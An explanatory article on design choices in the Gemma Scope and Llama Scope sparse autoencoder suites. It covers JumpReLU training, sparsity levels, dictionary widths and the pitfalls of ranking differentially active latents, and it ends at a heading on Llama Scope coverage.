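# Design choices in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope sparse autoencoder suites

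## Sparse autoencoders and the search for differentially active features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the long list of numbers that the language model computes for a piece of text and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Many of these directions track something a person can name, such as sarcasm or JSON formatting. This has made SAEs a common tool in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

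Training SAEs on a modern language model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers download pretrained ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and for a few layers of the 27B model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models.

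Researchers often use these suites to find which features are more active in one condition than in another, such as in reasoning text than in ordinary text. The resulting list is drawn from whichever dictionary the researcher loaded.

### Inside a transformer layer

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the path through the stack as a residual stream, in which every layer adds its output to each token's vector. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

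Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It projects the vector onto a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a layer does this to the vector $x_t$ at token $t$:

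$$x_t' = x_t + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad x_t'' = x_t' + \text{MLP}(x_t')$$

A researcher can read activations at three sites in these equations: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream $x_t''$ after both. A dictionary for the residual stream covers the accumulated result of all layers up to that point, while a dictionary for either of the other sites covers a single sublayer's contribution.

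### Superposition

These vectors are hard to interpret one coordinate at a time. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. There is more reason to expect it of MLP neurons, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but in language models they too are usually hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

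The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

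Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. If the five directions have length one, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a value of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two. Zeroing negative values removes the −0.81, and adding a small negative offset first removes the 0.31 as well. Serious errors arise mainly when several features are active together, which seldom happens if each is rare. The tradeoff is much better in high dimensions, because although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

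*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Some neurons must then be polysemantic, since there are too few to give each feature its own. It is less certain how far the toy results carry over to large language models, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors were cautious about this.

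### The equations

An SAE is meant to reverse superposition, that is, to recover from one activation vector the few features that are present in it. Take a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, read at one token and one site. The encoder turns it into $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

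$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each $i$ indexes one latent. The encoder determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the sum. The number of latents, $M$, is the width of the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "feature" for the concepts the language model is thought to represent, while He and colleagues also use it for the learned units. The stricter usage is safer because a latent may track a concept only loosely.

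Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity pressure $S$ with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

Two early SAE papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), used a ReLU activation, which zeroes negative values, and an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of all activations. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active latents. Llama Scope trains with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and so needs no penalty term.

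The sparsity penalty directly affects which latents fire. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the optimal code for an idealised dictionary of perpendicular unit vectors. Under an L1 penalty, every activation shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any that started below $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. A penalty on the number of active latents leaves an activation unchanged if its square exceeds $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise. Real dictionaries are less tidy than this idealised one, but the calculation shows how a weakly present concept can activate a latent in one dictionary but not in another that differs only in $\lambda$.

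### Sparsity and fidelity

Published dictionaries are usually accompanied by their L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, an L0 of 50 means that about 0.3% are active on average.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

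A score of zero means perfect reconstruction, and a score of one means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average. Delta loss measures how much the language model's next-token prediction loss (cross-entropy) rises when researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs.

Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They attribute this to the fact that a single sublayer adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output changes the stream little, whereas an error in the stream itself reaches every later layer. Delta loss is therefore a poor basis for ranking a residual-stream dictionary against an MLP dictionary.

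Good values on these measures do not guarantee that the latents correspond to concepts, and the field has no agreed measure of this correspondence. Fidelity still matters when comparing two conditions, because any difference that lies in the error $x - \hat{x}$ does not appear in the latents, so ranking them cannot reveal it.

### Feature splitting and dead latents

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrower dictionary. For example, the narrow dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, while the wide one might have separate latents for algebra and geometry. A difference between conditions that put the mathematics latent at the top of a ranked list may then be spread over several latents further down. In a related fault, feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its direction.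 Researchers disagree on whether the finer latents are the language model's real units or compounds that sparsity training rewards.

A dead latent never fires, or does not fire within a stated number of tokens. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), for example, uses a limit of 10 million tokens for an SAE with 2.1 million latents trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Dead latents count towards a dictionary's width but contribute nothing to a comparison.

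### How a comparison works

Several groups have used SAEs to compare conditions, for quite different purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what changes inside GPT-4o when training on bad advice makes it broadly malicious. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that separate names a model knows from names it does not. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared prompts with and without an added instruction, and Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared whole datasets, including the answers of rival chatbots. The procedure underneath is much the same:

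1. Choose the two conditions, A and B. They are usually two sets of texts for one model. Wang and colleagues instead gave the same 44 prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. Run the language model and record its activations at one layer and site.
3. Choose which tokens to encode, and compute $f(x)$ for each.
4. If a text has several chosen tokens, reduce them to one number $a_i$ per latent, by taking the average or the maximum.
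5. Compute for each latent how much A and B differ, and sort.

Step 4 matters because a latent that fires once in a 64-token text, with strength 32, has a maximum activation of 32 but an average of 0.5.

For step 5 there are two basic measures. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which latent $i$ fires, and $\bar{a}_i$ its mean activation over all texts, counting zeros. One can then rank latents by the difference in firing rate or by the difference in mean activation:

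$$s_i = p_i^A - p_i^B \qquad \text{or} \qquad m_i = \bar{a}_i^A - \bar{a}_i^B$$

A variant, Cohen's $d$, divides $m_i$ by the latent's standard deviation, pooled over both conditions.

| Study | Tokens encoded | Combined by | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | last token of the name | (one token) | difference in firing rate |
| Jiang and colleagues | whole document | maximum | difference in share of documents |
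| Wang and colleagues | all except the system message | average | difference in mean activation |
| Ma and colleagues | chunks of 64 tokens | maximum | Cohen's $d$ |
| Xie | last token of the prompt | (one token) | how often a latent is among the strongest |

Most studies also filter the list. Ferrando and colleagues discarded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens. Xie removed latents that were among the strongest in both conditions. In a test with instructions to answer in JSON, this removed two latents for general programming content and left three related to JSON.

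A high-ranking latent is still only a candidate that needs testing. Xie tested the three JSON latents by steering, which means adding each latent's direction to the model's activations. One produced valid answers 44% of the time, another 26%, and the third never. Wang and colleagues steered with each of 1,000 candidates from their ranking and kept ten.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose A and B contain 100 texts each, and each latent has one value per text. All figures in this table are made up.

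| Latent | Texts where it fires (A / B) | Strength when it fires (A / B) | Difference in firing rate | Difference in mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 / 30 | 2 / 2 | 0.60 | 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Q | 20 / 10 | 30 / 30 | 0.10 | 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 |
| R | 100 / 100 | 40 / 35 | 0 | 40 − 35 = 5.0 |

The latents rank P, Q, R by firing rate and R, Q, P by mean activation, so a researcher who reports only the top latent would report P in the first case and R in the second. They rank P, R, Q by Cohen's $d$, which is about 1.5 for P, 0.5 for R if its values have a standard deviation of 10, and 0.3 for Q.

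Latents like R do exist, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents in Gemma Scope that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. A ranking by firing rate is unlikely to pick up a latent that is always on, even if its strength changes a lot. A ranking by mean activation is instead biased towards latents with large activations.

In practice the choice of measure may matter less than in this example. On one dictionary for Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, by the ratio of firing rates, and by how well each latent alone separated the two kinds of text. The three top-100 lists overlapped substantially. But all the listed latents had first passed the same thresholds for effect size and significance, which would itself produce some overlap. The test also did not include the plain difference in mean activation.

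The choice of texts made a much larger difference. For each of six combinations of model and layer, Ma and colleagues used the same dictionary to list the top 100 latents for each of two collections of reasoning text. The two lists shared between 11 and 32 latents. Measuring the effect of the dictionary therefore requires holding the texts fixed and allowing for the latents that will differ by chance when there are tens of thousands of them.

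### What the user chooses

Loading a dictionary requires choosing a suite (and with it a language model), a layer, a site, a width and an L0. Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 dictionaries, and Llama Scope contains 256. For the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope offers seven widths, from 16,384 latents to about a million, each at several levels of L0.

Published comparisons cover little of this range. Ferrando and colleagues searched every layer but used the default L0 for each from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Jiang and colleagues relied mainly on one dictionary at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and Wang and colleagues on one at the middle layer of GPT-4o.

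Design choices such as which layers to cover may affect which differentially active features a search finds. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7–27% of latents changed after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. The changed latents mostly represented the structure of the prompt in early layers and the structure of the output in late layers. Latents for content such as sarcasm or refusal were clearest in the middle layers.

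Any published list of differentially active latents might have been different with another choice of dictionary. Latent numbering is arbitrary, so checking this requires a rule for when latents from two dictionaries count as the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things the rule could compare: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output, or verbal explanations. Whichever rule is used, a feature that is a single latent in one dictionary may be spread over several in the other, so a one-to-one match may not exist.

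## Gemma Scope on Gemma 2

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 as a free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, its family of open models. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. All the SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function and nearly the same training recipe. They differ in language model, layer, site, width, sparsity and number of training tokens.

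### The JumpReLU function

For each latent, the encoder first computes a pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$, the $i$-th entry of $W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$. JumpReLU then compares it with a threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\, H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

$H$ is the step function, which equals one for positive inputs and zero otherwise. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Each latent has its own learned threshold, which is always positive.

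*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) proposed JumpReLU for SAEs because of a weakness in ReLU. A latent's pre-activation can be high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through, so the latent fires on tokens that lack the feature. Lowering the encoder bias would stop that, but it would also reduce every correct activation by the same amount. JumpReLU has a separate threshold, so the SAE can set the low values to zero without shrinking the high ones.

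A JumpReLU latent never takes a value between zero and its threshold. If its pre-activation is just below the threshold in one condition and just above it in the other, its firing rate goes from 0 to 1 even though the language model's activations have barely changed. Checking the pre-activations of high-ranking latents is a quick way to catch this. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, so one condition may activate more latents than the other.

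### Training the threshold

Gemma Scope's loss adds a penalty on the number of active latents to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly, which does not work for the thresholds. On any single token, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ leaves the same latents on and off unless the pre-activation lies exactly at the threshold. The loss therefore does not change, so the gradient is zero and the threshold would stay at its starting value.

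The average loss over many tokens is better behaved, because even a small shift in the threshold switches the latent on or off for some of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often pre-activations lie right at the threshold. Raising the threshold turns the latent off on those tokens. For each token, this lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ and raises the reconstruction error by $I_i$ on average, and the threshold stops moving when the two balance. In the idealised dictionary that Ma and colleagues analysed, the average increase in error is $\theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which matches the cut-off they derived.

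In practice almost no token lies exactly at the threshold, so training has to rely on tokens close to it. It does so with a straight-through estimator, a method that keeps the true function when computing outputs but substitutes an invented gradient when updating parameters. Here the substitute treats the jump as a short ramp of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold. A token affects $\theta_i$ only if its pre-activation falls on the ramp, in which case it contributes

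$$\frac{I_i(x) - \lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

The width $\varepsilon$ is called the bandwidth. If it is too small, so few tokens fall on the ramp that the estimate is mostly noise, and the thresholds may fail to train, which leaves a dictionary that is not sparse. If it is too large, the estimate is steadier but biased, and reconstruction gets worse. After trying a range of values across layers and sites, Lieberum and colleagues chose 0.001 for the whole suite. This value applies to activations scaled to a mean squared norm of one, as they were in training.

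The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. It sends no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights, which learn purely to reconstruct.

### One token, step by step

The numbers below are invented, but they are in the units used for training. They show four latents of one dictionary on one token.

| Latent | Pre-activation | Threshold | Output with ReLU | Output with JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
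| A | 0.1200 | 0.0300 | 0.1200 | 0.1200 |
| B | 0.0203 | 0.0200 | 0.0203 | 0.0203 |
| C | 0.0150 | 0.0250 | 0.0150 | 0 |
| D | −0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU leaves two latents active, where ReLU would leave three. The reconstruction is the decoder bias plus 0.1200 times A's direction plus 0.0203 times B's. With $\lambda$ at 0.0006, the penalty for this token is 0.0012.

With a bandwidth of 0.001, the ramp extends 0.0005 on either side of each threshold. Only B is that close, so only B's threshold gets a gradient from this token. Suppose the remaining error $x - \hat{x}$ has a component of 0.01 along B's direction. Then $I_B$ is 2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0004, and the contribution to the gradient is (0.0004 − 0.0006) / 0.001 = −0.2. Gradient descent raises the threshold in response to this negative gradient, because B reduces the error on this token too little to justify its penalty. A real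 update averages over a batch of 4,096 activations.

After training, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the thresholds and biases by the scaling constant so that the dictionaries accept raw activations. The released values are therefore larger than those used in training. For example, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an average activation norm of 149 at layer 12 of the 2B model, for text from the Pile, a large public text collection. A training threshold of 0.02 at that layer becomes roughly 3.

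Raw norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and latent activations grow with them. If a researcher searches several layers by pooling their latents and ranking them by difference in mean activation, latents from the layers with the largest norms will tend to fill the top of the list. Firing rates and Cohen's $d$ do not depend on scale. The problem is smaller within a single dictionary because training holds every decoder direction at length one, so an activation of 5 always adds a contribution of length 5.

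### Sites

Gemma 2 normalises activations at both the start and the end of each sublayer, so a sublayer's "output" is ambiguous. For the MLP, Lieberum and colleagues took the vector after the final normalisation, which is what the sublayer adds to the residual stream. For the residual stream, they took the vector after the MLP output is added.

The attention dictionaries use the concatenated outputs of the individual heads, before the output matrix $W_O$ mixes them and before the final normalisation. Each latent's direction therefore splits into one block per head, so a researcher can see which heads contribute to it. However, these directions are in a different space from those of the other two sites. To match an attention latent with a residual-stream latent by comparing decoder directions, a researcher first has to pass the attention direction through $W_O$ and account for the normalisation.

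### Coverage

The full set of dictionaries, as Lieberum and colleagues list it, is as follows. Layers count from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.

| Gemma 2 model | Width | Attention and MLP | Residual stream | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 2^14 (16,384) | all layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| | 2^16 (65,536) | all layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| | 2^15, 2^17, 2^18, 2^19 | none | layer 12 | 8 billion |
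| | 2^20 (1,048,576) | none | layers 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 2^14 | all layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| | 2^17 (131,072) | all layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| | 2^15, 2^16, 2^18, 2^19 | none | layer 20 | 8 billion |
| | 2^20 | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |
| 27B base (46 layers) | 2^17 | none | layers 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion |
| 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | 2^14 | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion |
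| | 2^17 | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 8 billion |

The table lists about 430 combinations of model, layer, site and width, 408 of them in the four rows that cover every layer and site. The suite also includes transcoders for the 2B model, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and some experimental dictionaries for token embeddings.

Gemma Scope covers every layer at only two widths per model, 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B. Only the 16,384 width allows a layer-by-layer comparison of the two models at equal width. Even at that width, the 2B dictionaries have about 7 latents for each of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, while the 9B dictionaries have fewer than 5 for each of 3,584.

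Results on attention and MLP outputs can be tested at no more than two widths, and results on the 27B model at only one. Training length also varies with width, as the narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion.

Sparse layer coverage limits what a study can conclude about depth. *RepBench* (2026), which looks for representations of 94 capabilities, tested the instruction-tuned dictionaries at all three available layers. Its average scores on held-out benchmarks (chance is 0.5) were 0.65 at layer 9, 0.68 at layer 20 and 0.65 at layer 31. Layer 20 scored highest, but any of the 39 layers without such a dictionary might do better. Many software libraries count the embedding as hidden state 0, so it is easy to pair a dictionary with the wrong state when loading the files. The dictionary for layer 20 goes with hidden state 21, as the same table shows.

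### Sparsity levels and "canonical" dictionaries

Lieberum and colleagues controlled L0, the number of active latents, only indirectly, through the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. A dictionary's L0 depends on how training balances the sparsity penalty against reconstruction error, and the same $\lambda$ can produce quite different L0s at different layers. They therefore trained several dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ for each of the 430 combinations in the table, giving more than 2,000 dictionaries. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had also tried a penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target, $\lambda(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, and got L0s close to the targets with similar fidelity, but Gemma Scope uses the plain penalty.

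The file names include the resulting L0. In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository on Hugging Face, which covers the residual stream of the 2B model, the L0 values for layer 5 with 65,536 latents are 17, 29, 53, 105 and 211. For layer 12 with about a million latents, they include 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207. For layer 2 with 16,384 latents, they are 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304.

Many users never make this choice. A quick-start example in SAELens, a widely used library for loading and training SAEs, loads the "canonical" dictionary at layer 12. The model card in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* defines canonical dictionaries as those with an average L0 closest to 100, which Google expects to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". The label is based only on L0, not on the quality of the latents. A SAELens configuration file, fixed as of October 2024, lists the canonical dictionary for each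 layer.

Sometimes no available L0 is very close to 100. At layer 2 of the 2B model, the rule selects 141 because the next option down is 53. *SLAM* (2026), which marks generated text by steering latents for grammatical structure, found that the canonical dictionaries at layers 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 22 of the 9B model had L0s above 100, and replaced them with sparser ones. Neuronpedia's default can also have an L0 much lower than 100, such as 41 for *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*.

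The L0 labels are approximate because L0 depends on the text. For example, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 9-gemmascope-res-16k* page reports an L0 of 105.3 on the Pile for a dictionary labelled 100. Google also warns in its model card of small labelling errors and duplicate dictionaries, which may be why layer 2 has one dictionary labelled 141 and another labelled 142.

### Comparing layers

These differences can distort any claim about where in the model a feature is most active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the L0 of every dictionary used on the 9B model. With 131,072 latents on the residual stream, L0 is 52 at layer 12, 30 at layer 13 and 56 at layer 14. With 16,384 latents on the MLP outputs, it is 34 at layer 22, 73 at layer 23 and 32 at layer 24. The dictionaries at neighbouring layers differ in sparsity, and there is no sign that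 the language model itself does anything special at layers 13 and 23.

L0 equals the sum, over all latents, of the share of tokens on which each latent fires. The average latent in this example therefore fires almost twice as often at layer 14 as at layer 13. If a researcher counts the latents at each layer whose firing rate differs between conditions by more than a fixed amount, layer 13 is likely to have fewer, because its latents fire less often and their rates have less room to differ. A fixed cut-off for overly common latents, such as the 2% that Ferrando and colleagues used, also removes more candidates where L0 is high.

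The usual remedy is to choose dictionaries by L0. For its analyses of layers, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the dictionary closest to one target L0 at each layer. *SLAM* kept its L0s on the 9B model between 37 and 75, still a twofold range. By contrast, *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) compared the final layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using dictionaries of similar width, and used the canonical ones for Gemma. Similar width does not ensure similar sparsity, since a dictionary with 16,384 latents can have an L0 of 13 or 304.

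An equal L0 is an imperfect control because 50 latents may describe one layer's activations well and another's poorly. A more convincing check is to repeat the search at each layer with the next sparser and next denser dictionaries. If the peak stays at the same layer, it probably does not come from the choice of L0. Gemma Scope has enough sparsity levels to make this practical, and the check requires only a few more encoder passes over activations the researcher has already recorded.

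### What the reconstructions miss

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, mostly from the same kind of text as the training data. Delta loss was highest on the residual stream and varied smoothly with depth. Running everything in 16-bit rather than 32-bit precision made almost no difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, at a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs did. Human raters found the latents of the two about equally interpretable.

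Measures based on loss can make a dictionary look more complete than it is. Neuronpedia reports results for a layer 12 dictionary of the 2B model with 16,384 latents and a measured L0 of 80. The language model's loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and to 12.44 when the activation is removed. The dictionary therefore recovers 99% of the loss but explains only 75% of the variance. Ranking its latents cannot reveal differences that lie in the remaining 25%.

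Reconstruction quality also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on several parts of the Pile. It was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of formulaic exercises, and highest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suggest that the cause is the SAEs' training text, which came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models and was mostly English. The dictionary therefore probably has fewer latents suited to a language such as Finnish, so a concept that is equally active in English and Finnish text may appear stronger in English.

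Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. For SAEs with 131,072 latents at the middle layer of the 9B model, the error is close to zero on the first few tokens and then climbs quickly. It levels off after about 100 tokens for attention and more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* discarded the first 200 tokens of every text for this reason. The same effect distorts comparisons between short prompts and long documents, and comparing tokens at similar positions would reduce the distortion.

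### The ladder of widths

To study how width affects latents, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of six widths, doubling from 2^14 to 2^19 latents, on the same residual-stream activations at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B. They used matching values of $\lambda$ at every width. The million-latent dictionaries are not part of this comparison because they used a different range of $\lambda$. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the narrowest dictionary was trained on half as many tokens as the others, but it comes closer than any other in the suite to varying only width.

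Wider dictionaries reconstructed better at the same L0, although feature splitting means that the extra latents need not all stand for new concepts.

Lieberum and colleagues also counted how often each latent fired over 20,000 sequences, about 20 million tokens, in dictionaries with an L0 of about 50 on layer 20 of the 9B model. Most latents fired less often in wider dictionaries. If 50 latents are active per token, the average latent fires on about one token in 330 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on about one in 10,500 in a dictionary of 524,288.

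Comparisons that use a wider dictionary therefore need more text. In 10,000 tokens per condition, the average latent of the narrow dictionary fires about 30 times, which is enough to notice a doubling. In the widest dictionary, it fires about once. Most latents there won't fire in either condition, and many of those that fire in only one will do so by chance. The widest dictionary also has 32 times as many latents to test, so a fixed significance level produces many more false positives. A researcher who moves to a wider dictionary without collecting more text may get a longer but less reliable list of differences.

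At every width, a small group of latents does not follow this trend and fires extremely often. In dictionaries with 131,072 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 78, fired on more than a tenth of tokens, even at the highest L0. Their share of the activity is larger, because 78 latents that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens would account for about 8 of the latents active on an average token. They also tended to be harder to interpret. These latents are the most likely to top a ranking by mean activation, so their overall firing rate is worth checking before drawing conclusions from them. Dead latents are a smaller concern, because few latents in the JumpReLU dictionaries fired on less than one token in 10 million.

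The effect of width also depends on the layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of several tasks for SAEs, evaluated Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 to about a million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B. One task is to remove the model's knowledge of a subject by interfering with a few latents. Width affected scores on this task only at the earlier layers. At layers 19 and 31, the scores were near zero at every width.

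### Base dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model

Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on base models, but many comparisons concern chat behaviour, such as refusals. For the instruction-tuned 9B model, researchers can use dictionaries trained on that model at three layers or apply the base model's dictionaries at any of the 42 layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety and language identity are entangled in language models, did the latter, using base dictionaries with 16,384 latents at every layer.

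A test by Lieberum and colleagues supports using dictionaries trained on the base model with the instruction-tuned model. They had the instruction-tuned 9B model write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its residual-stream activations with dictionaries trained on each model. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as those trained on the instruction-tuned model, but the gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger. Rescaling the activations to match the norm of the base model's activations did not help.

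Their tentative explanation is that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones for chat that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base dictionary that lacks these new features would have worse FVU but hardly change the loss. If this is right, base dictionaries are well suited to finding old features that have become stronger or weaker, but poorly suited to finding new ones. Using them to search for differences between the base and tuned models would then return only old features, whether or not those were the main change.

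The dictionaries for the instruction-tuned model only partly solve this. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the same pretraining documents as before, not on conversations, and wrapped each document in the markers that Gemma uses for a user's message and a model's reply. The activations came from the tuned model, but the text rarely resembled the exchanges in which its chat features would be active. The researchers suggest that further training on chat data might improve the dictionaries. Google has since trained dictionaries for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, such as *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*.

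Loss is also an unreliable measure of reconstruction quality on user prompts, where replacing the tuned model's activations with a base dictionary's reconstruction sometimes lowered the loss. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which does not train a model to predict what users write, so a reconstruction that makes the model behave more like the base model can improve those predictions.

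### Start-of-sequence tokens

Gemma places a special token at the start of every text. Lieberum and colleagues excluded this token, along with end-of-sequence and padding tokens, from both SAE training and their metrics. The software that runs the language model still returns an activation for the first token, and the encoder will turn it into latents. Those latents have no clear meaning because the SAE was not trained on that token.

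The values can also be very large. Thresholds do not adapt to the size of the input, so an input with a very large norm can push latents far above their thresholds, whatever the text is about. In the instruction-tuned model, the tokens that open the user's turn have much larger norms than the rest, which is one reason Lieberum and colleagues left them out when training that model's dictionaries.

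Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the first token has the same activation in every text. Suppose a latent has a value of 500 on that token and zero everywhere else. If the texts in condition A have 32 tokens and those in condition B have 128, the latent's average is 15.6 in A and 3.9 in B. It would rank near the top of a list of differences in mean activation only because the texts in A are shorter. Taking the maximum instead of the average would give every text a value of 500, which would hide any real difference in how the latent responds to the content.

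Dropping the special tokens before combining values across a text removes both errors. For the instruction-tuned dictionaries, the researcher should also drop the fixed tokens that open the user's turn.

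## Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B

Llama Scope covers only one language model, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but treats every layer the same way. He et al. trained 256 dictionaries, all with a target of 50 active latents per token. Because the suite has only two widths and one sparsity level, users have far fewer choices to make than with Gemma Scope, but also fewer ways to test whether a result depends on the dictionary.

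### Coverage

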